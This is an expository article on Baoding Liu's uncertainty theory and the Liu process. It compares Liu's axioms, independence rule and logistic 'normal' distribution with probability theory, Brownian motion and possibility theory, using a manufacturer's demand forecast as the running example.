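# Liu processes and uncertainty theory as an alternative to Brownian motion for modelling belief about changing quantities

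## Background: belief degrees, frequencies and Brownian motion

A Liu process models a quantity that changes over time in a way nobody can predict exactly. It belongs to uncertainty theory, a calculus of degrees of belief that Baoding Liu, a mathematician at Tsinghua University in Beijing, founded in 2007 for cases where a forecaster has opinions but no data. Researchers use the Liu process to build integrals, differential equations and price models, just as they use Brownian motion, the standard continuous random process, in probability theory. The two processes give different forecasts from similar-looking inputs, so a forecaster choosing between them needs to know what each one assumes and whether Liu's reasons for a separate calculus are good.

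A manufacturer might have to decide today how large a plant to build for a new kind of product. The decision depends on total demand over the next five years, but there are no sales records, and no earlier product is similar enough for its records to be used instead. The manufacturer does have one market expert, whose best guess is 10,000 units a year, with a typical error of 2,000 units.

### Variation and lack of knowledge

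The figure of 2,000 is ambiguous. The expert may be sure of the average and mean that sales will vary around it, with each year's deviation independent of the others. Good years then partly cancel bad ones. If 2,000 is a standard deviation, the five-year total has an expected value of 50,000 and a standard deviation of 2,000 × √5, or about 4,500. Or the expert may expect steady sales but not know their level. A guess that is 2,000 too high in the first year is then 2,000 too high in every year. The errors add up instead of cancelling, and the standard deviation of the total is 2,000 × 5 = 10,000, more than twice as large.

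Year-to-year changes are variation between repeated trials, like rolls of a die. Ignorance of the level is epistemic uncertainty, which comes from lack of knowledge. A good market survey would reduce the expert's ignorance but not the year-to-year variation. Most real forecasts contain some of each, and the mix has a large effect on how wide the forecast should be. The arithmetic above uses only ordinary probability theory, though. A forecaster can put a probability distribution on an unknown level, so the distinction alone is no reason to look for an alternative to probability theory.

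Liu makes a related distinction between frequencies and belief degrees. A frequency is the share of trials in which an event happens. A belief degree is a number from 0 to 1 for how strongly a person believes that an event will happen. In *Uncertainty Theory*, the textbook that sets out his position most fully, Liu (2014) treats a frequency as a property of the quantity itself, unaffected by what anyone knows or prefers, whereas a person's belief degree changes when they learn something. He gives the example of a box of 100 balls, each red or black in unknown proportion. Nobody can determine the frequency of drawing red, but a person can still hold a belief degree of 0.5 that a draw will be red, since the two colours look equally likely.

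Liu thinks that samples and expert judgement are the only two ways to describe a quantity that nobody can predict exactly. One might answer that manufacturers are usually somewhere in between, with records of loosely similar launches that are too few or too different to count as samples but too informative to ignore. Liu's textbook includes chance theory, which another researcher, Yuhan Liu, introduced in 2013. Chance theory combines random quantities with quantities known only through belief degrees, but the modeller must still classify each input as one or the other.

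### Brownian motion

Forecasters who work in continuous time usually begin with Brownian motion, also known as the Wiener process. Write W(t) for its value at time t. Four properties define it:

1. It starts at zero: W(0) = 0.
2. Its paths are continuous, so the value never jumps.
3. Its increments are independent: the change over one stretch of time carries no information about the change over any stretch that does not overlap with it.
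4. Its increments are Gaussian: the change W(s + t) − W(s) follows the normal, bell-shaped distribution with mean 0 and variance t.

To turn this into a forecast, the modeller adds a trend and a scale:

X(t) = X(0) + μt + σW(t)

Here μ is the average change per unit of time and σ sets the size of the fluctuations. Let X(t) be the manufacturer's cumulative demand, with X(0) = 0, μ = 10,000 and σ = 2,000. At five years the forecast is a normal distribution with mean 50,000 and standard deviation 2,000 × √5, the same 4,500 or so that came from independent yearly fluctuations. About 95% of the probability lies between 41,200 and 58,800 units. Since the variance of W(t) is t, the standard deviation of the forecast grows with the square root of time: a four-year forecast is twice as wide as a one-year forecast, and a hundred-year forecast only ten times as wide. (For prices, which cannot fall below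 zero, modellers usually apply the same process to the logarithm.)

Brownian motion is appealing partly because it follows from few assumptions. If a quantity has continuous paths and independent increments, and its increments over equal lengths of time have the same distribution, then by a theorem of probability theory it must follow Brownian motion with some trend μ and scale σ. It follows that the increments are normally distributed. The central limit theorem also supports a normal distribution, because the sum of many small independent influences is approximately normal under very mild conditions, whatever the distributions of the individual influences. The two numbers μ and σ then determine the forecast for every horizon.

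The other part is the stock of tools. As Liu (2013) recounts in *Toward uncertain finance theory*, Louis Bachelier began the mathematical theory of market prices in his 1900 doctoral dissertation, which had little influence for more than half a century. Kiyosi Itô then invented a calculus for random processes in 1944 and stochastic differential equations in 1951, and Samuelson, Black and Scholes, and Merton built modern finance theory on them in the 1960s and 1970s. These tools are ready to use with Brownian motion, but anyone who starts from something else has to rebuild them, which is roughly what Liu and his colleagues set out to do.

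All of this requires a value for σ. With a long record, a forecaster can estimate σ from the scatter of past changes, but the manufacturer has no past changes to use. The expert can name a number, but that number is a belief. Letting the forecast widen with the square root of time then means assuming that the expert's errors cancel over the years as independent fluctuations do, which they won't if the expert is wrong about the size of the market.

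### Probability as a measure of belief

A long-established school holds that the expert's number needs no frequency behind it. On this view, called subjective probability, the probability of an event is the degree to which some person believes it will happen. Frank Ramsey in the 1920s and Bruno de Finetti in 1937 tied such degrees to betting. If someone's probability for an event is 0.3, that person would be willing to buy or sell, for 30 cents, a ticket that pays a dollar if the event happens. A person whose prices break the rules of probability is open to a sure loss, meaning a set of bets that loses money whatever happens. In 1954, Leonard Savage instead derived probabilities from consistency conditions on a person's preferences among actions. For a forecaster of this school, the manufacturer's missing records are only an inconvenience, because the expert's opinions, if consistent, already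 form a probability distribution, which the forecaster will revise as sales figures come in. Consistency is a weak requirement, since two experts can both meet it and still disagree wildly about demand.

### Liu's claim

Liu rejects the belief interpretation of probability. In his textbook, he accepts probability as a theory of frequencies, to be used only when the estimated distribution is close to the long-run frequency. He calls probability the only legitimate approach when samples are plentiful, and uncertainty theory the only legitimate one when only belief degrees are available. He thinks applying probability to beliefs is the worse mistake because it "may produce a big disaster", whereas applying uncertainty theory to frequencies gives a crude answer.

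Liu's uncertainty theory rests on four axioms and keeps much of probability theory. The belief degrees of an event and its negation still sum to 1, for example. For a single event the two theories often agree; a subjectivist facing the box of balls would also say 0.5. They differ in how they combine beliefs about several events. If an expert gives a belief degree of 0.75 to each of several independent events, a probabilist multiplies the degrees, so the belief that all the events will happen shrinks as their number grows. Liu takes the smallest degree, so the answer stays at 0.75 however many events there are. His best-known argument, about a truck that has to cross fifty bridges, depends on this difference. So, less visibly, does all his later work on change over time, because the path of a changing quantity consists of many increments and a forecast has to combine them.

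Liu argues that probability theory magnifies the error in an expert's belief degrees and that uncertainty theory does not. He cannot object to subjective probability merely because people's beliefs stray from the frequencies, since he holds that all belief degrees, including those that go into his own theory, are wrong in that sense, though some are useful. His objection is about particular rules for combining belief degrees, which one can check case by case, and it is much narrower than the slogan that probability is for frequencies only.

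### How the theory developed

Liu took his doctorate at the Chinese Academy of Sciences in 1993 and has been a professor at Tsinghua since 1998, according to Tsinghua University's page on him. The phrase "uncertainty theory" is older than the theory it now refers to. The first book with that title, Liu's *Uncertainty Theory* (2004), appeared in a Springer series on fuzziness and soft computing. In it, Liu used the phrase as a generic name for probability theory and two other theories, one for fuzzy events and one for "rough" ones. Fuzzy set theory, which Lotfi Zadeh introduced in 1965, describes vague categories such as "young" by grades of membership between 0 and 1. Liu's work thus began within the fuzzy tradition, but he has since broken with it and argues against fuzzy sets over several pages of the 2014 textbook.

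Liu dates the founding of uncertainty theory in its present sense to 2007, the year of the second edition. However, according to a review of the fourth edition, *Uncertainty theory* (2015), in the mathematical database zbMATH, the first two editions still relied on credibility measures, Liu's earlier tool for fuzzy events. The review calls the four editions "four very different books" and describes the uncertain measures of the fourth as somewhat more general than credibility measures.

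Liu added time to the theory in 2008, when he defined an uncertain process as a family of uncertain variables, one for each moment. An uncertain variable is his counterpart of a random variable, and "uncertain" is a technical term in this literature. The same work introduced an integral and the first uncertain differential equations. In 2009 Liu reworked the calculus around its own fundamental theorem and added the fourth axiom, which governs independent events. *Uncertainty Theory* (Yao, 2019), a chapter of a book on uncertain renewal processes, accordingly describes the theory as founded in 2007 and perfected in 2009. The Liu process has independent increments, and independence in Liu's sense dates only from the 2009 work. Liu first called this process the canonical process, still used that name in his 2013 survey, and had changed it to the Liu process by the 2014 textbook.

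The stated purpose also changed. In the preface to the third edition, from 2010, Liu motivated the theory with imprecise phrases such as "about 100km" and "middle age", which he said behave neither like randomness nor like fuzziness. Four years later, he opened with the manufacturer's problem, in which an event has no samples and someone has to consult an expert about it. Liu's Uncertainty Theory Laboratory at Tsinghua publishes the fifth edition itself. One version is dated 2014, but *A survey on Uncertainty Theory* (Kageyama and Liu, 2021) dates the edition to 2020, so the text has probably kept changing under the same edition number.

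Uncertainty theory now has a sizeable literature. For *A systematic review of uncertainty theory with the use of scientometrical method*, Zhou, Jiang and colleagues (2022) retrieved 1,004 journal articles published between 2008 and 2019. The review appeared in *Fuzzy Optimization and Decision Making*, one of the field's main outlets, which ran a special issue on uncertainty theory in 2013 with Liu among the issue's three editors. Other main outlets are the *Journal of Uncertain Systems* and the *Journal of Uncertainty Analysis and Applications*, whose first article was Liu's 2013 survey. The field also has a book series, Springer Uncertainty Research.

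Uncertainty theory is now applied well beyond operations research, where Liu started. The well-cited papers that CitEc, a citation index for economics, lists for *Fuzzy Optimization and Decision Making* include a model of the Shanghai interbank interest rate and an estimate of when COVID-19 began to spread in China. Reliability engineers also use the theory. In *Imperfect Debugging Software Belief Reliability Growth Model Based on Uncertain Differential Equation*, Zhe Liu and Rui Kang (2022) justify it by arguing that software failures involve epistemic uncertainty, which they think probability describes poorly. *High-order Uncertain Differential Equation and Its Application to Nuclear Reactors* (2024) applies uncertain differential equations to reactor physics.

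A thousand articles show that many people find the calculus usable, but they are weaker evidence that its foundations are sound, since most authors in the field take the axioms as given and often publish in journals and series devoted to the subject. The zbMATH reviewer, writing from outside the field, found the fourth edition much more readable than the first two, but complained that its bibliographic notes credit concept after concept to Liu and omit other researchers' preliminary ideas.

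## Uncertain measure: the four axioms

An uncertain measure, written M, gives every event a belief degree. To set one up, a modeller lists all possible outcomes in a set Γ. An event is a set of outcomes, such as all those in which yearly demand exceeds 12,000 units. If Γ is infinite, the modeller picks a σ-algebra, which is a collection of sets that includes Γ, the complement of each member and every countable union of members. Probability theory starts in the same way, but the two theories differ in the rules that the numbers must obey. Liu's four axioms are shown here beside their counterparts in probability, which mostly go back to Andrey Kolmogorov's axioms of 1933.

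| Axiom | Uncertain measure | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Normality | M{Γ} = 1 | P(Γ) = 1 |
| Duality | M{A} + M{not A} = 1 | P(A) + P(not A) = 1, a consequence of additivity |
| Countable subadditivity | M{A₁ or A₂ or …} ≤ M{A₁} + M{A₂} + …, for any events | P(A₁ or A₂ or …) = P(A₁) + P(A₂) + …, for events that exclude one another |
| Product | M{A₁ × A₂ × …} = the smallest of M₁{A₁}, M₂{A₂}, … | P(A₁ × A₂ × …) = P₁(A₁) × P₂(A₂) × … |

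In the last row, each numbered measure covers a separate question, and A₁ × A₂ means that A₁ happens in the first and A₂ in the second. Any M that meets the first three axioms is an uncertain measure, and the fourth gives the rule for combining several. Kolmogorov had no product axiom. Probability theory defines events as independent when their probabilities multiply, and a theorem guarantees that a joint measure with this property exists. Liu would rather make the product rule a fourth axiom of probability, so that people who apply the theory have to justify multiplying.

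The first three axioms imply that an event never has a lower belief degree than an event it contains. If A is contained in B, then "not A" and B together cover all of Γ, so 1 ≤ M{not A} + M{B} = 1 − M{A} + M{B}, which gives M{A} ≤ M{B}. Earlier versions of the theory listed this property, monotonicity, as a separate axiom.

### A three-state example

Suppose the manufacturer's expert sorts yearly demand into three states: a (between 8,000 and 12,000 units), b (below 8,000) and c (above 12,000). The expert's belief degrees are as follows.

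| Event | Belief degree | Opposite event | Belief degree |
|---|---|---|---|
| {a} | 0.6 | {b, c} | 0.4 |
| {b} | 0.3 | {a, c} | 0.7 |
| {c} | 0.2 | {a, b} | 0.8 |
| Γ = {a, b, c} | 1 | the impossible event | 0 |

Normality holds because Γ gets 1, and duality holds because each row sums to 1. Subadditivity holds for pairs of states because 0.8 ≤ 0.6 + 0.3, 0.7 ≤ 0.6 + 0.2 and 0.4 ≤ 0.3 + 0.2. It also requires the degrees of events that together cover Γ to sum to at least 1. A single state and its opposite pair sum to exactly 1, and any two pairs sum to at least 0.7 + 0.4 = 1.1. The product axiom applies only when there is a second question. If the expert gives 0.5 to the separate event that a competitor enters the market, the belief degree for state a together with a competitor is the smaller of 0.6 and 0.5, which is 0.5. The corresponding degrees for b and c are 0.3 and 0.2.

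The expert's degrees for the three single states sum to 0.6 + 0.3 + 0.2 = 1.1, although exactly one state must occur. No probability measure allows this. The excess arises because b and c get 0.3 and 0.2 separately, but the event that one of them occurs gets only 0.4. If the degrees were prices for tickets that each paid one dollar if their state occurred, buying all three would cost $1.10 and return exactly $1. In a betting defence of the axioms, Liu tries to explain why this is acceptable.

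In general, three numbers can serve as the belief degrees of three single states if no two of them sum to more than 1 and all three sum to at least 1. The total can therefore be as high as 1.5, with 0.5 for each state.

### Reasons for duality and subadditivity

Liu bases duality on what he calls the law of truth conservation. Classical logic has a law of excluded middle, by which a proposition is either true or false, and a law of contradiction, by which it is not both. Liu partly agrees with some people's view that neither law holds once truth comes in degrees, but he insists that the truth values of a proposition and its negation must still sum to 1. This rule is weaker than the two classical laws and is equivalent to them when there is no uncertainty. He also appeals to habit, arguing that if someone says a proposition is true with belief degree 0.6, everyone will take it to be false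 with degree 0.4. Li (2015), in *Maximum-mean uncertain measure*, likewise describes duality as an extension of the law of contradiction.

The argument for duality is persuasive if a belief degree divides one unit of confidence between an event and its negation, but less so if it measures how much evidence supports the event. Someone facing Liu's box of red and black balls in unknown proportion has almost no evidence for either colour. In the theory of belief functions, an alternative to probability, that person could give each colour 0.2 and leave the other 0.6 uncommitted. Duality requires the two degrees to sum to 1, so red gets 0.5 whether the box is known to hold fifty balls of each colour or could hold any mixture. At least for this event, neither an uncertain measure nor a single probability can distinguish evenly balanced evidence from no evidence.

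Liu gives an example of what could happen without subadditivity. Each of three states is assigned 0, and every event that contains at least two of them is assigned 1. This satisfies normality, duality and monotonicity, but it violates subadditivity because two states assigned 0 form an event assigned 1. The axiom also has to cover infinite sequences. For example, a function could assign a set of real numbers 0 if the set is bounded, 1 if its complement is bounded, and 0.5 otherwise. No finite collection of sets violates subadditivity, but the intervals from −1 to 1, from −2 to 2 and so on are each assigned 0, while their union is the whole line, which is assigned 1.

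These examples show why unions need some upper limit, but ordinary additivity would also rule the examples out. Liu does not require additivity because, he says, many surveys found that people's belief in a union is neither the sum of their separate beliefs, as in probability, nor the largest of them, as in possibility theory. He concludes that there may be no exact rule. A subjectivist could accept those surveys and reply that they describe mistakes, since additivity is a standard for consistent belief that people often fail to meet.

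### Independence as the smallest degree

Let A be the event that a regulator approves the manufacturer's product on time, and B the event that a supplier keeps its price unchanged. Both have belief degree 0.5. If they are independent in Liu's sense, the belief degree that both happen is the smaller of their two degrees, so M{A and B} = 0.5. Liu's definition applies the same rule to the negations, so A without B, B without A, and neither also have degree 0.5 each. By duality, M{A or B} = 1 − M{neither} = 0.5. The union of independent events always has the largest of their degrees. In probability theory, if A and B were independent with probability 0.5 each, their intersection would have probability 0.25 and their union 0.75.

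"Exactly one" has belief degree 0.5, even though "both" and "at least one" have the same belief degree. M is not additive, so subtracting one of those degrees from the other does not give the degree of "exactly one". That event contains A without B, so by monotonicity it gets at least 0.5. Its opposite, "both or neither", contains "both", so it gets at least 0.5 too. By duality the two degrees sum to 1, so each is exactly 0.5. Every event that one can build from A and B gets 0.5, apart from the impossible event and the certain one.

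If A has degree 0.7 and B has degree 0.6, the rule gives 0.6 to A and B together, 0.4 to A without B, 0.3 to B without A, and 0.3 to neither occurring. The union gets 0.7. If A and B were probabilistically independent events with probabilities 0.7 and 0.6, their intersection would have probability 0.42 and their union 0.88.

In probability theory, if events A and B have probabilities 0.7 and 0.6 and nobody knows how they are related, the probability that both happen can be anywhere from 0.3 to 0.6. It is 0.6 when B never happens without A. Liu's value for an intersection is therefore the highest that any dependence between the events would allow, and his value for a union is the lowest.

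This fits cases like the expert who misjudges the size of the market, whose yearly forecasts succeed or fail together. But a probabilist would call those forecasts strongly dependent, whereas Liu applies the minimum to events he calls independent, and to every combination of them at once. If two events A and B each have probability 0.5 and always happen together, A without B has probability 0, but Liu gives it 0.5. He gives 0.5 to all four combinations of A and B happening or not, and no probability distribution can reproduce these values because they sum to 2. The rule is therefore not equivalent to assuming perfect correlation. Possibility theorists had used the same minimum before Liu, under names such as "noninteractiveness".

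A modeller who chooses the product axiom also assumes independence, because events from separate uncertainty spaces are always independent in Liu's sense once the axiom has joined the spaces. If the modeller puts approval and price in separate spaces, the degree of belief that both events occur is therefore the smaller of their two degrees. Liu defends this rule mainly with his bridge argument.

### The maximum uncertainty principle

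The product axiom gives a value only to what Liu calls rectangles, which are events that combine one separate claim about each question, such as "approved and price unchanged". Many events are not rectangles, including "exactly one of the two happens" and "the two regions together buy more than 20,000 units". Liu extends the measure to these events with the maximum uncertainty principle, which is not one of the four axioms. He regards an event as most uncertain when its belief degree is 0.5, so if several values are reasonable, the modeller should choose the one closest to 0.5. If there is no information, the modeller should choose 0.5.

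For a joint event E, the extension works like this:

1. Find the rectangle inside E with the highest belief degree. If that degree is above 0.5, it becomes M{E}.
2. Otherwise, do the same for "not E". If its best rectangle has a degree r above 0.5, then M{E} = 1 − r.
3. If neither degree is above 0.5, M{E} = 0.5.

The first two cases cannot conflict. A rectangle inside E and one inside "not E" have no outcome in common, so their claims about at least one question are incompatible. The belief degrees of incompatible claims about a single question sum to at most 1, so the degrees of the two rectangles do too, and they cannot both exceed 0.5.

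The third case can arise in simple problems. Suppose three firms compete for two contracts, each contract goes to one firm, and an expert gives each firm a degree of 0.4 for each contract. These degrees are admissible because any two sum to less than 1 (0.8) and all three sum to more than 1 (1.2). Let E be the event that the same firm wins both contracts. The highest degree of any rectangle inside E is 0.4, for a particular firm winning both. The highest inside "not E" is also 0.4, the smaller of 0.4 for a particular firm winning the first contract and 0.6 for one of the other two winning the second. Monotonicity and duality therefore restrict the degree of E to between 0.4 and 0.6, and Liu's principle selects 0.5. A probabilist who thought the three firms equally likely to win and the contracts independent would give E a probability of one third.

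Peng and Iwamura proved that the extended measure satisfies the first three axioms, so the construction is at least consistent. In *Uncertainty measures*, a survey of alternatives to probability, Cuzzolin (2021) nevertheless calls the extension "rather cumbersome and unjustified" and says the same of the support for the axioms generally. The criticism is fair for events like the two contracts, where the calculation only narrows the measure to between 0.4 and 0.6 and a convention determines the value. It matters less for forecasts that add quantities up. Liu proves in his polyrectangular theorem that, for staircase-shaped events, the measures of the best rectangles inside and outside sum to 1, which leaves no range to choose from. The event "the two regions together buy at most 20,000 units" is a limit of such staircases, which Liu notes the theorem also covers.

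The principle can also produce uncertain measures from other kinds of measure. In *単調核による Uncertain測度の構成*, a Japanese paper on constructing uncertain measures, Hou and colleagues (2013) start from a set function μ that is normal, monotone and subadditive, and whose values shrink to 0 as events shrink to the empty set. This function need not obey duality, but it gives each event A a range from 1 − μ(not A) to μ(A). They prove that choosing the value in each range closest to 0.5 yields an uncertain measure. Liu uses the same method to define conditional uncertain measure, which updates belief degrees on new information.

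As a rule for ignorance, the principle has one clear advantage. Someone who knows nothing about the colour of a ball might give red a probability of one half if the alternatives are red and blue, but one third if they are red, light blue and dark blue. Under Liu's principle, red gets 0.5 either way. The disadvantage is that a very specific claim can get as much belief as a vague one. If nobody had any information about demand, "exactly 10,000 units" would get 0.5, the same as "any other number". Liu could reply that people always know enough to doubt such an exact figure, but the modeller then has to add that knowledge separately, because it does not follow from the axioms.

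### Compared with a probability measure

Every probability measure is an uncertain measure, because it satisfies Liu's first three axioms. An uncertain measure is a probability measure exactly when it is additive, meaning that the belief degree of a union of mutually exclusive events equals the sum of their degrees. Liu still denies that probability theory is a special case of uncertainty theory, because probabilities of independent events multiply. He is correct, and this is consistent with every probability measure being an uncertain measure, because his objection concerns the rule for combining several measures.

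Without additivity, a measure can take far more numbers to specify. A probability measure on ten states needs nine, because the ten state probabilities sum to one and the probability of any other event is a sum of theirs. An uncertain measure on ten states can need 511, which is more than any expert will supply. There are 1,022 events besides the impossible and the certain one, and duality halves the count because the measure of an event determines that of its complement.

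Li therefore proposes a construction that needs only one confidence value per state. The belief degree of an event is the highest confidence inside it, divided by the sum of the highest confidences inside and outside it. In Li's example, ten friends estimate a colleague's age. The ages 41, 44, 45, 46 and 47 get confidences of 0.4, 0.8, 0.8, 0.9 and 0.9, so the belief degree that the colleague is at most 45 is 0.8 / (0.8 + 0.9), or 0.471. Asking the friends directly and averaging their answers gave 0.472. The match is close, but this is only one case, and the colleague himself supplied the confidence placed in each friend. The same formula gives the five separate ages belief degrees that sum to about 2.25.

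### Compared with a possibility measure

Possibility theory, which grew out of fuzzy sets, gives the union of any events the largest of their values. Liu's theory applies this rule only to independent events. In the three-state example, {b} and {c} have values 0.3 and 0.2, but {b, c} gets 0.4 rather than 0.3, so M is not a possibility measure.

A possibility measure can satisfy Liu's axioms only if it gives every event a value of 0 or 1, which leaves no uncertainty to model. An event and its negation together cover Γ, so the larger of their two possibility values must be 1, and duality would then make the other 0. Possibility theorists do without duality by using a second number, necessity, which is 1 minus the possibility of the negation. An event about which nothing is known has possibility 1 and necessity 0.

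The historical link between the theories is the credibility measure in Liu's first two editions, which averages possibility and necessity. If three states have possibilities 1, 0.6 and 0.2, the first has necessity 1 − 0.6 = 0.4, so its credibility is 0.7. The other two have necessity 0, so their credibilities are 0.3 and 0.1. Averaging restores duality, and every credibility measure is an uncertain measure. However, credibility keeps part of the maximum rule, because a union of events whose credibilities are all below 0.5 gets the largest of those values. The earlier three-state example breaks this rule too, so some uncertain measures are not credibility measures. Hou and colleagues instead choose the value closest to 0.5, which would turn the same possibilities into 0.5, 0.5 and 0.2. Duality alone therefore does not determine how to convert a possibility measure into an uncertain measure.

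Liu also objects that possibility measures can treat an event and its opposite as equally likely. If a quantity might well be exactly 100 but could easily be something else, "exactly 100" and "not 100" can both have possibility 1, which he finds absurd. A possibility theorist would answer that possibility 1 means only that nothing rules the event out, not that it is likely. Both events also have necessity 0 here, which means that neither is certain to any degree. Liu's own axioms allow a similar result. An exercise in his textbook builds an uncertain measure on the real numbers from a curve whose highest value is 0.5. If the curve is continuous and peaks at 100, "exactly 100" and "not 100" both get a belief degree of 0.5. Other uncertain measures avoid this result, so it doesn't refute his theory, but his objection doesn't clearly show that the theory is better than possibility theory.

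### Compared with a Choquet capacity

Whether an uncertain measure is a capacity depends on the definition. Broadly defined, a capacity is any monotone function that assigns 0 to the impossible event and 1 to Γ. *On Jensen's inequality for generalized Choquet integral* (Szeligowska and Kaluszka, 2016) uses this definition and shows that every uncertain measure satisfies it, with the same short proof of monotonicity as above, and Cuzzolin agrees that every uncertain measure is a capacity in this sense.

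Gustave Choquet's theory of the 1950s also has a narrower sense, which is important for random sets. Imagine a storm that floods a random part of a region, and let T(A) be the probability that the flood reaches area A. The flood reaches both A and B with probability T(A) + T(B) − T(A or B), which cannot be less than the probability that it reaches their overlap. It follows that:

T(A or B) + T(A and B) ≤ T(A) + T(B)

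A function with this property is 2-alternating. A Choquet capacity in the narrow sense must satisfy this inequality, similar ones for three or more sets, and a continuity condition.

The three-state example already fails for two sets, {a, b} and {b, c}. Their union has degree 1 and their overlap {b} has degree 0.3, totalling 1.3, but the degrees of the two sets sum to only 0.8 + 0.4 = 1.2.

The conflict is general, because any uncertain measure that is also a Choquet capacity in the narrow sense must be a probability measure. If M is 2-alternating, the inequality holds for "not A" and "not B". Duality lets us replace the measure of each event with 1 minus the measure of its complement, which gives the same inequality in the opposite direction, so the two sides must be equal. For events that exclude each other, this equality is ordinary additivity, and countable subadditivity extends it to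 infinite sequences.

An uncertain measure can also fail to be continuous. In another of Liu's examples, every non-empty set of real numbers with an upper bound gets the same belief degree, say 0.3. The belief degree that demand is at most x is then 0.3 however large x is, although demand is certain to be finite. A probability would approach 1 as x grows. This measure satisfies Liu's axioms, so a modeller who wants belief degrees to approach 1 as well has to assume continuity separately.

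## Uncertain variables and the normal uncertainty distribution

The manufacturer needs to forecast a number, but belief degrees apply to events. An uncertain variable connects the two. It is a function ξ that assigns a real number to every outcome in Γ, so that "ξ lies in B" is an event for every Borel set B. Borel sets include all intervals and almost any other set a forecaster could want. Probability theory defines a random variable in the same way, with a probability measure in place of M.

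The uncertainty distribution of ξ is the function

Φ(x) = M{ξ ≤ x}

so Φ(12,000) is the belief degree that demand is at most 12,000 units. By duality, the belief degree that demand is higher is 1 − Φ(12,000). Peng and Iwamura showed that, technicalities aside, any non-decreasing function with values between 0 and 1 can be an uncertainty distribution, unless it is 0 everywhere or 1 everywhere. Constant functions qualify, as in the earlier example with 0.3 for every x, and Liu proposes Φ(x) = 0.5 for a "completely unknown number".

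Most of the theory uses distributions that Liu calls regular, which rise continuously and strictly from 0 to 1. A regular distribution Φ has an inverse, and Φ⁻¹(α) is the α-quantile, as in probability theory. The belief degree that ξ is at most Φ⁻¹(α) is α.

### The belief degree of an interval

A probability distribution determines the probability of any interval by subtraction. If demand is below 8,000 with probability 0.3 and at most 12,000 with probability 0.8, it lies in between with probability 0.5. An uncertainty distribution only sets limits. The expert in the three-state example has these same belief degrees, 0.3 and 0.8, but gives the middle range 0.6. Subadditivity rules out anything under 0.8 − 0.3 = 0.5, and monotonicity rules out anything over 0.7, the belief degree that demand is not below 8,000. Every value from 0.5 to 0.7 satisfies the axioms. In general, if Φ is continuous,

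Φ(b) − Φ(a) ≤ M{a ≤ ξ ≤ b} ≤ the smaller of Φ(b) and 1 − Φ(a)

Liu accepts that the distribution alone usually cannot give the exact belief degree of an interval, and he thinks nobody needs it in practice. He is roughly right for wide intervals. The belief degree of the interval from the 2.5% quantile to the 97.5% quantile is between 0.95 and 0.975, which is precise enough for most purposes. But for a short interval around the median, the limits are close to 0 and 0.5. Under the maximum uncertainty principle, the belief degree would then be 0.5 however short the interval is. A manufacturer whose plant is profitable only if demand is very close to 10,000 units therefore learns almost nothing from Φ.

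For the same reason, the slope of Φ is not a density. The area under it between a and b equals only the lower limit on the uncertain measure of that interval.

### Expected value and variance

Liu defines the expected value through one-sided events:

E[ξ] = ∫₀^∞ M{ξ ≥ x} dx − ∫₋∞⁰ M{ξ ≤ x} dx

Φ determines all of these belief degrees, so it also determines the expected value. For a regular distribution, E[ξ] is the average of the quantiles, ∫₀¹ Φ⁻¹(α) dα. The expected value of a sum of independent uncertain variables is the sum of their expected values, but this may not hold without independence. In one of Liu's examples, two variables have expected values of 0.9 and 0.8, and their sum has an expected value of 1.9. In probability theory it would be 1.7, even if the variables were dependent.

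Variance is harder. It is the expected value of (ξ − e)², where e is the expected value of ξ, so calculating it requires the belief degree that ξ is far from e in either direction. That event is a union of two tails. Φ gives the belief degree of each tail, but the union could have any value from the larger of the two up to their sum. Liu therefore stipulates that the calculation should use the sum, which leads to

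V[ξ] = ∫₀¹ (Φ⁻¹(α) − e)² dα

Liu's variance formula is a convention that takes the highest value the axioms allow, whereas in probability theory the same formula follows from additivity. If M is a credibility measure and the distribution is symmetric, the measure of the union of the two tails is only the larger of their measures, and the original definition of variance gives exactly half the stipulated value. Liu's own maximum uncertainty principle would give a variance about 6% lower than the stipulated one for the normal uncertainty distribution. The description of σ as a standard deviation in this literature therefore relies on the stipulated formula.

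### The normal uncertainty distribution

Liu's standard bell-type distribution, N(e, σ), has the distribution function

Φ(x) = 1 / (1 + exp(π(e − x) / (√3 σ)))

and the inverse

Φ⁻¹(α) = e + (√3 σ / π) ln(α / (1 − α))

The normal uncertainty distribution is the logistic distribution with mean e and standard deviation σ, as Klein and Mangold (2015) point out in *Cumulative Paired φ-Entropy*. In probability theory, "normal" refers to the Gaussian, which is a different curve. The definition has stayed the same in recent work. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2024) use this inverse to solve differential equations in *The Inverse Uncertainty Distribution of the Solutions*, and Wei uses it to model Chinese loan rates in *Parameter Estimation for Ornstein-Uhlenbeck Process Driven by Liu Process*.

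The table compares the quantiles of the two distributions, in standard deviations above the mean.

| Level | Normal uncertainty distribution | Gaussian |
|---|---|---|
| 75% | 0.61 | 0.67 |
| 90% | 1.21 | 1.28 |
| 95% | 1.62 | 1.64 |
| 97.5% | 2.02 | 1.96 |
| 99% | 2.53 | 2.33 |
| 99.9% | 3.81 | 3.09 |
| 99.99% | 5.08 | 3.72 |

For yearly demand with e = 10,000 and σ = 2,000, the 97.5% quantile is about 14,040 units under Liu's distribution and 13,920 under the Gaussian, a difference too small to affect the size of a plant. At 99.9%, the quantiles are about 17,600 and 16,200. Liu's distribution gives a belief degree of about 1 in 8,700 that demand exceeds 20,000, while the Gaussian probability is about 1 in 3.5 million. These differences are no reason to prefer either calculus, because they come from the logistic curve, which probabilists can also use.

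The heavier tail matters more for prices and other quantities that must be positive, whose logarithms Liu models with N(e, σ). The expected value of such a quantity is infinite when σ is at least π/√3 (about 1.81), whereas it would be finite for every σ if the logarithm were Gaussian.

### The maximum-entropy argument

Chen and Dai gave the main theoretical reason for choosing the logistic curve in 2011. They used an entropy that Liu had defined two years earlier:

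H[ξ] = ∫ S(Φ(x)) dx, where S(t) = −t ln t − (1 − t) ln(1 − t)

The integral runs over all real x. S(t) is 0 when t is 0 or 1 and reaches its maximum, ln 2, when t is 0.5. H therefore adds up, over every threshold x, how undecided the forecaster is about whether ξ exceeds x. Under the maximum-entropy principle, the forecaster chooses the distribution with the highest entropy among those that fit what they know, so that the choice assumes as little as possible beyond that knowledge. Chen and Dai proved that if only the expected value e and the variance σ² are known, H is at most πσ/√3, and that N(e, σ) reaches this maximum.

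Liu and Ma (2023), in *On the Entropy and the Maximum Entropy Principle of Uncertain Variables*, and Klein and Mangold give short proofs. The entropy equals

H[ξ] = ∫₀¹ (Φ⁻¹(α) − e) ln(α / (1 − α)) dα

By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, this integral is at most πσ/√3, because the integral of (Φ⁻¹(α) − e)² is σ² and the integral of ln²(α / (1 − α)) is π²/3. Equality holds only when Φ⁻¹(α) − e is proportional to ln(α / (1 − α)), which makes Φ⁻¹ the inverse distribution of N(e, σ).

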